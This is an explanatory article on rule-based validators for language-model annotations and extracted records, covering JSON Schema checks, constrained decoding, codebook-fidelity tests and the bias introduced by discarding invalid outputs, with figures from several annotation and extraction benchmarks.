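# Rule-based checks on language-model annotations: what they catch and what they miss

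## What a well-formedness check tests

Annotation means attaching labels or other symbols to text, such as a topic for a news report, a part of speech for a word, or a diagnosis code for a doctor's note. In *A Formal Framework for Linguistic Annotation*, Bird and Liberman (2000) define it broadly as any symbolic description of particular portions of an existing linguistic object, which includes both syntax trees and speech transcripts. Social scientists call much the same work coding, after the code book that lists the categories. People long did this work by hand, but language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, now do much of it and produce labels faster than anyone can read them. Many projects therefore use a second program to check the model's output against fixed rules.

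That second program is a validator, which accepts or rejects an annotation without access to the right answer. An annotation is well-formed, or valid, if it satisfies every rule. It is correct if it matches what the project's written instructions, properly applied, assign to the text. A valid annotation can be incorrect, and how often that happens depends on the task, the model and the rules.

### One sentence and three bad outputs

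A project needs an annotation scheme, which sets out the permitted labels, and guidelines, which explain how to decide between them. (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, draw the line between the two in this way.) Small projects often put both into one short codebook. Here is an invented one for sorting news sentences by topic:

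> Labels: politics, business, sport, other. Choose business when the main news is a payment, a price or a company's results, even if the company is a sports club. Choose sport for matches, training and injuries.

The sentence to label is "Rovers sold their striker to a Spanish club for £40 million on Monday." Under this codebook the answer is business. An expert who had read the codebook would record that answer as the reference annotation, or gold label, and the project would score the model against it. The model has to reply in JSON, a common text format for records with named fields, and the record has one field, called topic. Suppose that three runs give these outputs:

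- `Happy to help! This one is about business.`
- `{"topic": "finance"}`
- `{"topic": "sport"}`

The friendly reply is not JSON, so the program that should turn it into a record fails. The finance record is valid JSON, but it fails the check because "finance" is not on the list of permitted labels. The sport record passes because it has the right format, the right field and a permitted label, but the label is wrong. It is the worst answer of the three, since the friendly reply names the right topic and "finance" is nearly a synonym of the right label.

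### The kinds of rule

Rules differ in how much information they need. In *Data Validation*, van der Loo and de Jonge (2020) define a validation rule as a true-or-false test that at least one possible dataset passes and at least one fails. They sort rules into levels, from those that need a single value to those that combine several variables, measured on several kinds of thing at several times. The validator for Universal Dependencies, a large multilingual collection of syntax trees, also has levels. Rules for language-model output can be ordered similarly, from those that check the format of the reply to those that check its relation to the source text.

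The output must parse, meaning that a program can turn it into a data structure. To build a dataset of experiments on cold spray, a way of coating surfaces with metal powder, *HUGO-CS* (2026) used a model to extract results from scientific articles. The paper describes replies that had braces in the wrong order, were cut off at the length limit, or opened with "I'd be happy to" and contained no data. Constrained decoding, which blocks any continuation that would break the required format, prevents many such failures.

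The check next compares the record's fields and types with a schema, a formal description of which fields a record has, what type of value each one holds and which values it permits. Two validators can disagree about the same output. If a field should hold the number 42 and the model returns "42" in quotation marks, a strict validator rejects the record and a lax one converts the value. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) used Pydantic, a Python validation library, in its default lax mode, which also ignores fields that the schema does not mention.

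A closed list is a complete list of permitted values, such as the four topics in the codebook. Numeric ranges and spelling patterns specify the permitted values where a list would be too long. Other rules check whether fields agree with one another, because two values can each be valid alone but impossible together. In an example from van der Loo and de Jonge, a person whose job status is "employed" must be at least 15 years old. Verma required a numeric confidence score to match the category of confidence stated next to it.

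Trees and graphs also need rules about shape. In a dependency tree, one word is the root, and every other word has one head, which is the word it depends on, and a named relation to that head. Štěpánek lists tests of this kind for a large Czech corpus in *Post-annotation Checking of Prague Dependency Treebank 2.0 Data*: every identifier must be unique across the corpus, every reference must lead to a unit that exists, and the technical root must come first in the order of nodes.

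Finally, a project can require the model to copy the words that support its label, and the validator can search for those words in the source. With the Rovers sentence, "for £40 million" passes, but "a £40m fee" fails even though it means the same.

### Why the rules mostly leave out the meaning

The wrong record from the example, `{"topic": "sport"}`, would be correct for a different sentence, such as "Rovers beat Wanderers 3–0." A validator whose only input is the record must return the same result for both sentences, so no rule about the record alone could reject the error without also rejecting a correct annotation elsewhere. Adding more such rules does not help, because rules on parsing, types, lists, agreement between fields and the shape of a tree compare the output only with itself or with a list, not with the annotated sentence.

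The search for quoted words uses the sentence, but only as a string of characters. If the record also had an evidence field, the label "sport" with the evidence "sold their striker" would pass as long as those words appeared in the sentence, even if the label were wrong.

Some checks go a little further and apply linguistic rules. The guidelines for the Prague treebanks say that a word depending on a noun is an attribute. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that applies this automatically, using parts of speech from an earlier layer of annotation. The rule catches an adverbial label on a word that depends on a noun, but it cannot determine whether the word should depend on that noun. Such linguistic rules also have exceptions. An attribute in the Prague corpus may have only certain kinds of parent, mainly nouns, but Štěpánek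 notes that almost any word can serve as a name, as in "the new Wash and Go".

### How much a pass is worth

Let P(correct) be the share of all outputs that are correct and P(pass) the share that the validator accepts. The interesting quantity is P(correct | pass), the share of accepted outputs that are correct. By definition it equals the share of outputs that are both correct and accepted, divided by P(pass). If the validator never rejects a correct output, then every correct output is also an accepted one, and

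P(correct | pass) = P(correct) / P(pass)

Suppose a model produces 1,000 labels, of which 800 are correct, and the validator rejects 50, all of them wrong. Accuracy among the accepted labels rises from 80% to 84.2% (800/950). The other 150 wrong labels pass because they are well-formed. To raise accuracy among accepted labels to 95%, the validator would have to reject 158 of the 200 wrong labels.

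The gain comes entirely from invalid outputs, so it disappears as models get better at following formats. If every output passes, P(pass) is 1 and the formula returns the original accuracy. In a small example from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), a model scored ten conversations for how specific a student's study goal was, and a schema required an integer from 0 to 2. All ten scores were in range. Three matched the experts' scores, and the other seven were each one point too high. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.222. Fang and colleagues read the model's stated reasons and found that they confused specific goals with measurable ones. Revisions to the prompt eventually raised alpha to 0.894. Ten conversations are too few to estimate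 an error rate, but *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), a larger test, found that even models with more than 97% schema compliance got 17–31% of values wrong.

The validator's log gives P(pass) in the formula, but estimating P(correct) requires someone to compare a sample with reference annotations, which also contain errors. Klie and colleagues cite estimates of 6.1% wrong labels in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, and 23.9% in TACRED, a dataset of relations between entities such as people and organisations. Even the lower of these error rates is larger than the 4.2-point gain in the example above.

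A false alarm is a check's objection to a correct annotation. If the validator rejects a fraction f of the correct outputs, the formula becomes

P(correct | pass) = P(correct) × (1 − f) / P(pass)

so the simpler version is really a ceiling. Let the validator in the example reject 40 correct labels along with the 50 wrong ones. Accuracy among the 910 survivors is 760/910, or 83.5%, and the project has lost 40 good labels. The break-even point comes when the validator rejects correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate, here a quarter of each. Accuracy among accepted labels is then 80%, exactly as before, and beyond that point the check makes the surviving data worse.

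False alarms on this scale are quite possible when the rule concerns format. Verma analysed 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, of which 1,126 failed validation. The most common fault was a Markdown fence, the row of marks that chat programs put around code, which made 681 outputs unparsable. After the fence was removed, 48.0% of these passed. The rest had another violation, usually a field that was too long. A fence is hardly evidence that the answer inside it is wrong, but Verma did not score the content, so we don't know how many of those outputs were correct.

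In one case, a GPT-5.6 model returned the identifier `888_7th_avenue` for a street address. This matched the name but broke the schema's rule that identifiers begin with a lower-case letter. The identifier `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task didn't include an instruction to add a prefix. The failure could be considered a false alarm or the result of a badly specified task. Either way, the rule disproportionately excludes things whose names begin with a digit, so the lost annotations are not a random sample.

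### What projects do with the verdict

The formula describes a filter, which discards whatever fails. Filtering is easy, but it can bias the set of articles that remains. In *HUGO-CS*, unparsable replies were most frequent among the longest ones, which contained the most experiments, so a filter would have disproportionately removed the richest articles. The project instead used the check as a gate, which held back failed outputs, and people labelled those articles by hand.

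A check can also trigger a retry. Verma's pipeline sent the model the error message and allowed up to three further attempts, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for business scholars, recommends a similar limit. Suppose all 50 rejected labels in the example come back valid after retries, and half of them are now correct. The project then has 1,000 labels, of which 825 (82.5%) are correct. This is lower than the filter's 84.2% but covers every text. The other 25 retried labels are still wrong, but the check no longer flags them.

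Automatic repair carries the same risk. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a system for marking personal data in web traffic that replaces an unlisted label with the most similar listed one if the similarity clears a threshold. Otherwise, the system discards the annotation or flags it for another query. In the news example, such a repair might well change "finance" to "business" and be correct. Repair loops, which send back or change an output until it passes, still need separate scoring because of this risk.

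Finally, the result of the check can be reported as a score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests publishing the share of invalid outputs as a separate diagnostic. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark on whether proposed changes to a mathematical library are merged, counts invalid outputs as errors in its accuracy figures. That is reasonable for anyone who needs a working system, but a low score may then reflect poor judgement or poor formatting. The benchmark's software reduces this problem by extracting the JSON from code fences and stray text before validating it. A validity rate on its own also combines different kinds of failure. Verma complains that a reply with no JSON and a faithful street address each count as one failure.

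### Checks on human annotators

Well-formedness checks predate language models. Government statisticians have long applied them to survey data, under the name "edit rules", and builders of linguistic corpora applied them to annotators' work. In 1993 Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English, in which annotators corrected part-of-speech tags that a program had assigned. The editing software compared each correction with a list of 48 legal tags. This stopped typing slips, but it could not determine whether "Japanese" in "Japanese industrial managers" was a proper noun, as the program had tagged it, or an adjective, as an annotator retagged it, because both tags are legal. To measure accuracy, Marcus and colleagues compared annotators' work with a carefully corrected benchmark, and found that 4.0% of tags differed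 when annotators corrected the program's output and 5.4% when they tagged by hand.

Rule-writing went much further in the Prague treebanks. Hladká and Pajas (2001), in *Post-annotation Checking of the Treebank*, compared each hand-assigned base form and tag with the output of an automatic morphological analyser. For the next version of the corpus, Štěpánek counted 469 procedures that searched for suspicious data, 135 that repaired it, and 196 that carried lists of known exceptions and had to report no errors on the finished corpus. The annotation guidelines inspired most of these procedures. The checking process made 361,136 changes to the deepest layer of annotation, though some of these updated old work to follow new rules rather than correcting mistakes. In 2010 Mikulová and Štěpánek used automatic checks to measure the error rate of individual annotators, much as the reported score does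 for models. Klie and colleagues found automatic checks in only 34 publications, about 11% of those with human annotation, and advise having a person confirm whatever a check flags.

Mikulová and colleagues tested whether such checks make annotation more accurate. Four annotators drew dependency trees for Czech text, sometimes starting from a parser's draft and sometimes from nothing. In some conditions they could run nine sets of rules on each tree and fix what the rules flagged. Without the rules, they attached 96.5% of words to the right head whether or not they started from a draft. With the rules, the figure was 96.8% from a draft and 95.9% from nothing, and neither result was a significant improvement. The researchers had expected a larger benefit and suspect that nine sets of rules were too few. When annotators could also look at a second, hand-made analysis of the same sentence that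 dealt largely with its meaning, the figures with the rules rose to 97.6% from a draft and 97.8% from nothing, both significant gains. With the second analysis but without the rules, the figures were 97.5% and 97.0%.

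## Extracting data into a fixed schema

Many projects need a record of several values from each document, such as the supplier, date and total of an invoice. The rules for such records are among the simplest that validators apply, and software can enforce most of them while the model is generating the record. In four benchmarks from 2026, valid records still contained many wrong values.

### What a JSON schema can state

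Developers usually describe the record in JSON Schema, a standard language whose keywords each restrict some part of a JSON document. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested models on office emails, one of which reminds an employee to return one tablet, two VR headsets and one digital camera by 23.11.2023. A simplified schema for that email could look like this:

```
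{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "borrower": {"type": "string"},
   "return_date": {"type": "string",
                   "pattern": "^[0-9]{2}\\.[0-9]{2}\\.[0-9]{4}$"},
   "equipment": {"type": "array", "items": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "kind": {"enum": ["tablet", "headset", "camera", "laptop"]},
       "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}},
     "required": ["kind", "quantity"]}}},
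 "required": ["borrower", "return_date", "equipment"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The keyword `required` lists the fields that must be present, `type` sets the kind of value each field holds, and `enum` lists the allowed values. `pattern` sets the format of a string, here two digits, two digits and four digits separated by full stops. The last line forbids fields that the schema does not declare, which would otherwise pass.

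These rules still let some invalid values through. The date pattern accepts 99.99.2023. A schema can also describe a field in words, but the validator doesn't check values against the description. In Tenckhoff and colleagues' schema for IT support tickets, the description of the severity field suggests High, Medium or Low, but the schema doesn't limit the field to those values, so "rather annoying" would pass.

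### How constrained decoding enforces a schema

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding changes these probabilities before a token is chosen. The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion in which the fields of an object become a chain of rules, a list becomes a rule that can repeat itself, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives. At each step the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to 1. For example, if the schema requires a number for `quantity`, the model can write `2` after `"quantity":`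 but not `"two"`.

The constraint divides the probability of each permitted token by Z, the total probability that the model gave to all permitted tokens. In the news sentence about the Rovers striker, the right topic was business. Suppose each label is one token, and the model gives "finance" 0.5, "business" 0.3 and "sport" 0.2. The grammar bars "finance", so Z is 0.5, and "business" rises to 0.6 and becomes the most probable label. If the probabilities were instead 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, "sport" would be the most probable permitted label. Without the constraint, the model would have written "finance" and the validator would have rejected it, but "sport" is a valid label, so no check flags the error.

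Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, extended the calculation to a whole answer of T tokens:

P(correct answer, constrained) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

None of the Z values along the correct answer exceeds 1, so the constraint cannot make that answer less likely. The proof assumes the same prompt, the same reasoning before the answer, and a correct answer that obeys the constraint. If the model already follows the format perfectly, every Z is 1 and the constraint has no effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found this pattern in function calling, where a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. Enforcing it for Qwen3-8B raised format validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5.

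In practice, constrained decoding does not always produce valid output. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compared six constrained-decoding programs on real schemas and found that they supported different features. The decoder in *DConstrain* (2026) failed on 1,072 schemas, 18.6% of its test set, either because they used keywords it did not support or because it ran out of time or memory. A grammar also permits text that never ends. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) describes decoders that keep opening legal nested objects without completing a record. Raising the length limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made little difference.

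### What a schema cannot express

A grammar of this kind keeps track of position, such as which bracket is open and which field comes next. It does not follow a chain of references from one entry to another. Consider a graph stored as a list of links:

`[{"from": "a", "to": "b"}, {"from": "b", "to": "a"}]`

Both entries have the right fields and permitted values, so the list is valid, but together they form a cycle. JSON Schema has no keyword that forbids cycles, so a schema-valid dependency parse may not be a tree. A separate program can check for cycles by following the links, and it is far easier to write than a grammar that allows only the possible trees for one particular sentence. Such a grammar could be written in principle because the number of trees is finite, but a ten-word sentence already has a billion.

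A schema does not refer to the source document either, but a project can add a separate check that does. Ahn, Son and Yu (2026) did this in *STAGE* when they built training data from spreadsheets. A program split each record into single values, searched for each value in the source table, and discarded examples with values it could not find. This check removes examples with made-up names, but a number from the wrong row still passes.

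### Whether valid structure costs accuracy

Some experiments found that constraints caused large losses in accuracy, although Nguyen and colleagues' proof suggests that they are harmless at worst. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models with under 2 billion parameters short synthetic problems, such as two-step arithmetic. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. When the software enforced a schema with room only for the answer, all outputs were valid and 11.0% of answers were right. In a second test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share of fully correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. All 104 incorrect entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting.

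Nguyen and colleagues attribute most such losses to unequal comparisons, in which the prompt or the output format changed along with the constraint. When they kept both the same, constrained models consistently matched or outperformed unconstrained ones. This could explain Ray's first result, because an answer-only schema gives a small model no space to work out a sum before answering. The calendar result is harder to explain, since both conditions required the same object. Perhaps the grammar barred the spacing or field order the model would normally have used, in which case the proof's assumptions fail. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely before applying the constraint.

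Tenckhoff and colleagues tested the trade-off on more realistic records. They ran 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 995 emails of five types, and added GPT-4o for reference. They compared five ways of asking for JSON. The two best both put the schema and an example in the prompt, and one of them also enforced the schema during decoding. These are the totals across models:

| | Schema in prompt only | Schema also enforced |
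|---|---|---|
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing values or fields | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |

(The first and last rows count records, and the middle rows count individual faults.) Enforcement eliminated nearly all the failed outputs, but the number of fully correct records fell slightly, probably because a model that would have skipped a field now has to put something there. The effect varied by model. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 433 fully correct records to 364, while the 1.5-billion version, which had often left out required fields, improved.

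"Fully correct" here means identical to the reference, so a reworded description of a computer fault counts as a mistake. GPT-4o also wrote the emails from finished records, and people then checked them. This makes the emails tidier than real ones. Each email is also meant to contain every value in its record, so the benchmark barely tests what models do when information is missing.

Constraints help most when the model produces the right value in the wrong format. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. When extracting data from a receipt, two of the models wrote prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) where the schema required numbers. Enforcing the schema raised their accuracy on that task from 0 to 100%.

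### How often valid records are wrong

In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) collected 93,695 requests that users of a web-scraping library had sent to language models in 2025, mostly to GPT-4o-mini. For a subset, they had GPT-5-nano write new records and discarded the invalid ones, so 100% of the new records complied with the schema, compared with 83.7% of the original records. Three of the researchers then checked 100 of the new records against the web pages. They changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%), removed 44 and added 23. Only 23 records needed no edits.

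The 31.7% figure could be too high or too low. The annotators replaced paraphrases with the page's own words, so some of the values they changed were not false. They also started from the model's draft, so they may have left plausible errors in place. On the same 100 pages, newer models also had high validity but much lower content scores. GPT-5.6 had 100% valid records and a value score of 0.595, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 98% and 0.499. The value score gives text partial credit for overlapping words, which works badly on short strings such as names, so it is not the share of correct values. It also favours GPT-5-nano, which scored 0.640, because the reference answers began as its drafts.

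*The Structured Output Benchmark* used a stricter score on a larger test. It gave each of 21 models a text, a question and a schema. The models ranged from 8-billion-parameter open models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best value accuracy was 83.0% (GLM-4.7) on 5,000 records from Wikipedia passages, 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) on 209 records from document images, and 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 115 records from recorded meetings. These three models produced valid JSON 97.2%, 99.5% and 86.0% of the time, respectively.

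All the models received text transcripts instead of images or recordings, so the benchmark does not measure vision or hearing, and the drop from text to audio is not evidence of poor hearing. The meeting transcripts were about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages, and the questions asked for things like decisions and action items, which people can word in many ways. A value counted only if it matched the reference exactly at the same position in the record, so "First of December" scored zero against "December 1st", and correct items in a different order also scored zero. An invalid record scored zero throughout. A softer score that gave credit for shared words reached at most 46.4% on the meetings, so strict matching explains some of the low result but probably not all of it.

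Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, let each field have its own test: an exact match for identifiers, a tolerance for amounts, and a language model's judgement for names and for matching up list items. They ran six models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families on 35 PDF documents with human-made reference records. On sports results, 27 of 30 outputs (90%) were valid, but only 45 of 360 fields passed (12.5%). The share of correct values may be higher, because structural differences can fail a whole list even if most of its values are right. The sports schema has only 12 fields, while each document holds about a hundred values, mostly in nested lists of athletes.

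The hardest schema had 369 fields and covered company financial reports. None of the 42 outputs was valid. Nineteen were empty, and 20 had a comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON forbids. A short script could remove such commas, but the benchmark gave every invalid output zero, so its score for these reports doesn't measure how many figures the models read correctly. All six models now have successors.

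Constrained decoding should prevent stray commas, so Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with each provider's structured-output mode. Validity across all documents fell from 51% to 37%. One reason was that these modes support only part of JSON Schema. All three providers rejected the CV schema, although 62% of CV outputs had been valid when the schema was given in the prompt.

### The errors that pass

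The equipment email shows the main ways a valid record can be wrong. The simplest is a wrong value, such as one headset instead of two. Both numbers pass because the schema requires only a whole number of at least 1. Ray's 180-minute meeting is the same type of error.

A record can also omit an item. If the model lists the tablet and the headsets but not the camera, the record passes because the schema allows a list of any length. Requiring three entries would reject correct records of smaller loans. In one of Chavan's tasks, the model had to call two functions, a web search and an email, but the schema required only one call. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without constraints. Omission becomes a serious problem in long documents. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models often stop partway through long lists. Their benchmark, *ExtractBench*, comes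 from a company that sells extraction software and is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. The score ignores the order of list items, so reordering cannot explain the drop.

The opposite error is an invented item, such as a laptop that the employee never borrowed. A schema can encourage invention if it requires a staff number and does not permit null, JSON's empty value, because a constrained model then has to write something even when the email contains no number. Ferguson and colleagues count omission and invention separately because omission loses true information and invention adds false information. A required field can also hold filler. Chavan's 1-billion-parameter Llama model made both function calls under constraint and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2.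 3. 4. 5."

Finally, a real value can end up in the wrong field. The date the employee borrowed the equipment would pass a check on the return date, because both have the same format. Zhang and colleagues point to dense forms, which repeat dates and amounts in the same format. They also point to tables where a header spans several columns and the model reads the numbers correctly but assigns them to the wrong column.

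### What happens when a project drops invalid outputs

The bias that could have affected the cold-spray dataset can be large. In Brach and colleagues' collection, the share of valid responses fell from 98% to 20% when the schema had seven or more levels of nesting.

Suppose a collection has 800 short documents that list 5 items each and 200 long ones that list 100 each. If 98% of the short documents and 20% of the long ones yield valid records, the project keeps 784 short documents and 40 long ones. The average number of items per document falls from 24 in the full collection to 9.6 in the surviving data. Checking the accuracy of the surviving records won't reveal this drop, because it occurs even if they are all correct.

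Accuracy figures have the same bias. In Ferguson and colleagues' main test, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid outputs, with 80.4% of fields passing. But only 13 of its 35 outputs were valid, and 10 of those came from credit agreements, the easiest type of document. Its pass rate was 4.0% when invalid outputs were counted as failures. Neither figure estimates how well GPT-5 would have done on the other 22 documents if its outputs had been valid.

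Requests can be filtered out before the model writes anything. Brach and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its provider's structured-output mode, and 99.9% of the requests that the provider accepted produced valid records. But the provider rejected 4.5% of requests with the simplest schemas and 91% of those with the most complex, excluding requests that hit a rate limit. Ahn and colleagues left 53 of their 851 test schemas out of the constrained condition because the decoding software could not handle them.

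Weighting can correct some of the bias. In the example, one in five long documents passes, so counting each of these five times, with a small adjustment for the short ones, brings the average back to 24. This assumes that the long documents that passed resemble the ones that failed, which is doubtful if the very longest fail most often. Weighting is also impossible when no documents pass, as happened with the 369-field financial reports. The only remedies there are to repair the outputs or fill in the records by hand.

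## Category labels, medical codes and quoted evidence

In many annotation tasks, the model outputs a single label from a closed list rather than a full record. The validator only has to check that the label is on the list. Some projects also require the model to quote the passage that supports the label, and a program searches for the quotation in the source. Both checks are exact and take little computation. Researchers have used them on political codebooks, medical codes and transcripts of AI agents, and in each case many valid labels were wrong.

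### Testing whether a model uses the codebook

Different projects define the same word in different ways. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest category. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) uses this example to explain the risk that a model may apply the general sense of "protest" it learned in training instead of the definition in the prompt. A check that the label is on the permitted list would miss this error, because "protest" is on the list under either definition.

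Halterman and Keith prepared three codebooks with hand-labelled texts. They cover political violence in Pakistan (12 categories), American protests (8) and policy positions in party manifestos (142). They also designed seven tests:

| Test | What the researchers do | What counts as a pass | Hand-labelled texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Read the ordinary output | It contains a permitted label | No |
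| Definition recovery | Submit a definition copied from the codebook | The model returns its label | No |
| Codebook examples | Submit an example copied from the codebook | The model returns its label | No |
| Order invariance | Reverse or shuffle the categories in the prompt | The labels stay the same | No |
| Exclusion criteria | Add an exclusion to the codebook, a trigger word to the text, or both | The label is right in every combination | Yes |
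| Generic labels | Rename the categories LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | The model returns the name attached to the right definition | Yes |
| Swapped labels | Attach each category's name to a different definition | The model returns the name attached to the right definition | Yes |

The legal-labels test is the only one of the seven that is a list check and that a validator could run on finished annotations. The others need new runs of the model. Definition recovery and the codebook examples need no hand-labelled texts because the codebook contains the answers. The order test compares the model's answers with one another, so it can reveal inconsistency but not which answer is right. The last three tests change the prompt or the text and compare the results with reference labels.

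The exclusion test adds an absurd rule to the codebook, that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence mentioning elephants to the document. The model is tested with both additions, with each one alone, and with neither. It should drop the label only when both are present. A model that ignored the additions would still be right in the other three combinations, so a pass requires correct answers in all four.

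Halterman and Keith ran the tests on the Pakistan codebook with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three did well on legal labels, definition recovery and the codebook examples, but all four changed some labels when the categories were reordered. Two models went on to the tests that need reference labels. Both did poorly on the exclusion test and lost accuracy when the category names were generic or swapped.

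The two researchers also read a sample of Mistral-7B's outputs. All 24 outputs for the Pakistan codebook followed the label instructions, but 12 misapplied the categories. The list check was more useful for the manifestos, where the model had 142 names to choose from and so more ways to get one wrong. Of 62 manifesto outputs, 45% broke the label rules, for example by giving several labels or inventing one.

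One manifesto sentence called for more education funding, and the model labelled it "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". The codebook excludes education from WELFARE_POSITIVE. The legal-labels test looks for a permitted label anywhere in the output, so it would accept this answer, while a validator that compared the whole output with the list of permitted labels would reject it. Both would accept WELFARE_POSITIVE alone, even though it is wrong here. In another case, the model labelled a news report RALLY. The word "rally" appeared in the report's first sentence, but the text fitted the definition of DEMONSTRATION.

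Halterman and Keith measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds. The better of two models scored 0.57 on the Pakistan texts, 0.65 on the protests and 0.21 on the manifestos. They also removed parts of the Pakistan codebook to see which ones mattered. Without the examples and clarifications, Mistral-7B did better with the category names alone than with the names and their definitions.

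### When names and definitions conflict

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, extended the swapped-label test to ten different rearrangements of each of the three codebooks. Suppose the definition of a riot now carries the name ASSASSINATION. For a text about a riot, the answer ASSASSINATION follows the supplied definition and RIOT follows the original codebook. Any other permitted label follows neither. Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 documents per codebook:

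| Output | Protests | Pakistan | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the supplied definition | 10.8% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Follows the original codebook | 55.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Another permitted label | 32.4% | 65.3% | 57.9% |
| Not a permitted label | 1.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |

A list check removes only the bottom row. For the manifestos, it would raise the share of accepted labels that follow the supplied definition from 3.2% to 3.5%. In a smaller test with 200 documents per codebook, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, always gave a permitted label. It followed the supplied definition for 24.5% of the protest texts, 24.5% of the Pakistan texts and none of the manifesto sentences.

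These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary projects, because no real codebook labels riots as assassinations. On the Pakistan texts, most answers matched neither the old names nor the new ones, so the swap seems to have disrupted the model's labeling as well as exposing its reliance on names. Mishra and colleagues note that their test measures whether a model adopts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can learn a new boundary for a category, which is what most codebooks require. The models tested were also open models with at most 70 billion parameters, much less capable than the best current models.

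*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested finer distinctions between categories. The models read a news report and labelled what one named actor did to another. In the codebook, announcing a hunger strike is THREATEN, carrying it out is PROTEST, and ending it is YIELD. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average F1 of 0.457 when the prompt contained only the category names. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633, so the models did use the codebook.

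But when He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy hardly changed (0.619 before and 0.625 after), so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that the labels depended on the order of the entries. When they swapped the names, F1 ranged from 0.064 to 0.191 across prompting methods. Some of the original names remained elsewhere in those prompts, so contradictory instructions may explain part of the low score. An older system did much better on the original task, with an F1 of 0.824. It tests hand-written statements against the text and combines the results in a fixed decision tree, which builds the codebook's distinctions into the procedure.

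Training on labelled examples can raise a model's accuracy without making it more likely to follow the definitions it is given. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan texts from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each of the three datasets and repeated the swapped-label test. In all 60 comparisons, the trained model gave the original label more often than the untrained one. Answers that followed the supplied definition increased reliably in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 2 points. So if a project revises its definitions after training a model, the model may keep applying the old ones.

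Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues retrieved labelled texts similar to the one the model had to label and used them as examples. When they reassigned every definition but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B's F1 against the new codebook was at most 0.025. When they relabelled the examples to match, it was between 0.485 and 0.704. Anyone who changes a definition should therefore also update the labels on the examples.

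These scores depend on the reference labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives three reasons why a model's label might differ from the reference: the model failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook does not specify the distinction, or the reference label is itself ambiguous or inconsistent. Halterman and Keith judged the reference wrong in 4–10% of the outputs they read. In the protest data, Mishra and colleagues found 40 training texts that appeared more than once with conflicting labels. A validator that checks one record at a time would accept these labels, but a program that groups identical texts can find the conflicts without knowing which label is right.

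### Medical codes

Closed lists in medicine are much longer. The second edition of the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which family doctors use to record symptoms, diagnoses and procedures, has about 1,300 categories. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 437 expressions in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a search engine for these codes. For each expression, the search engine supplied a list of similar phrases with their codes. The model had to choose one code or return an empty answer if none fitted.

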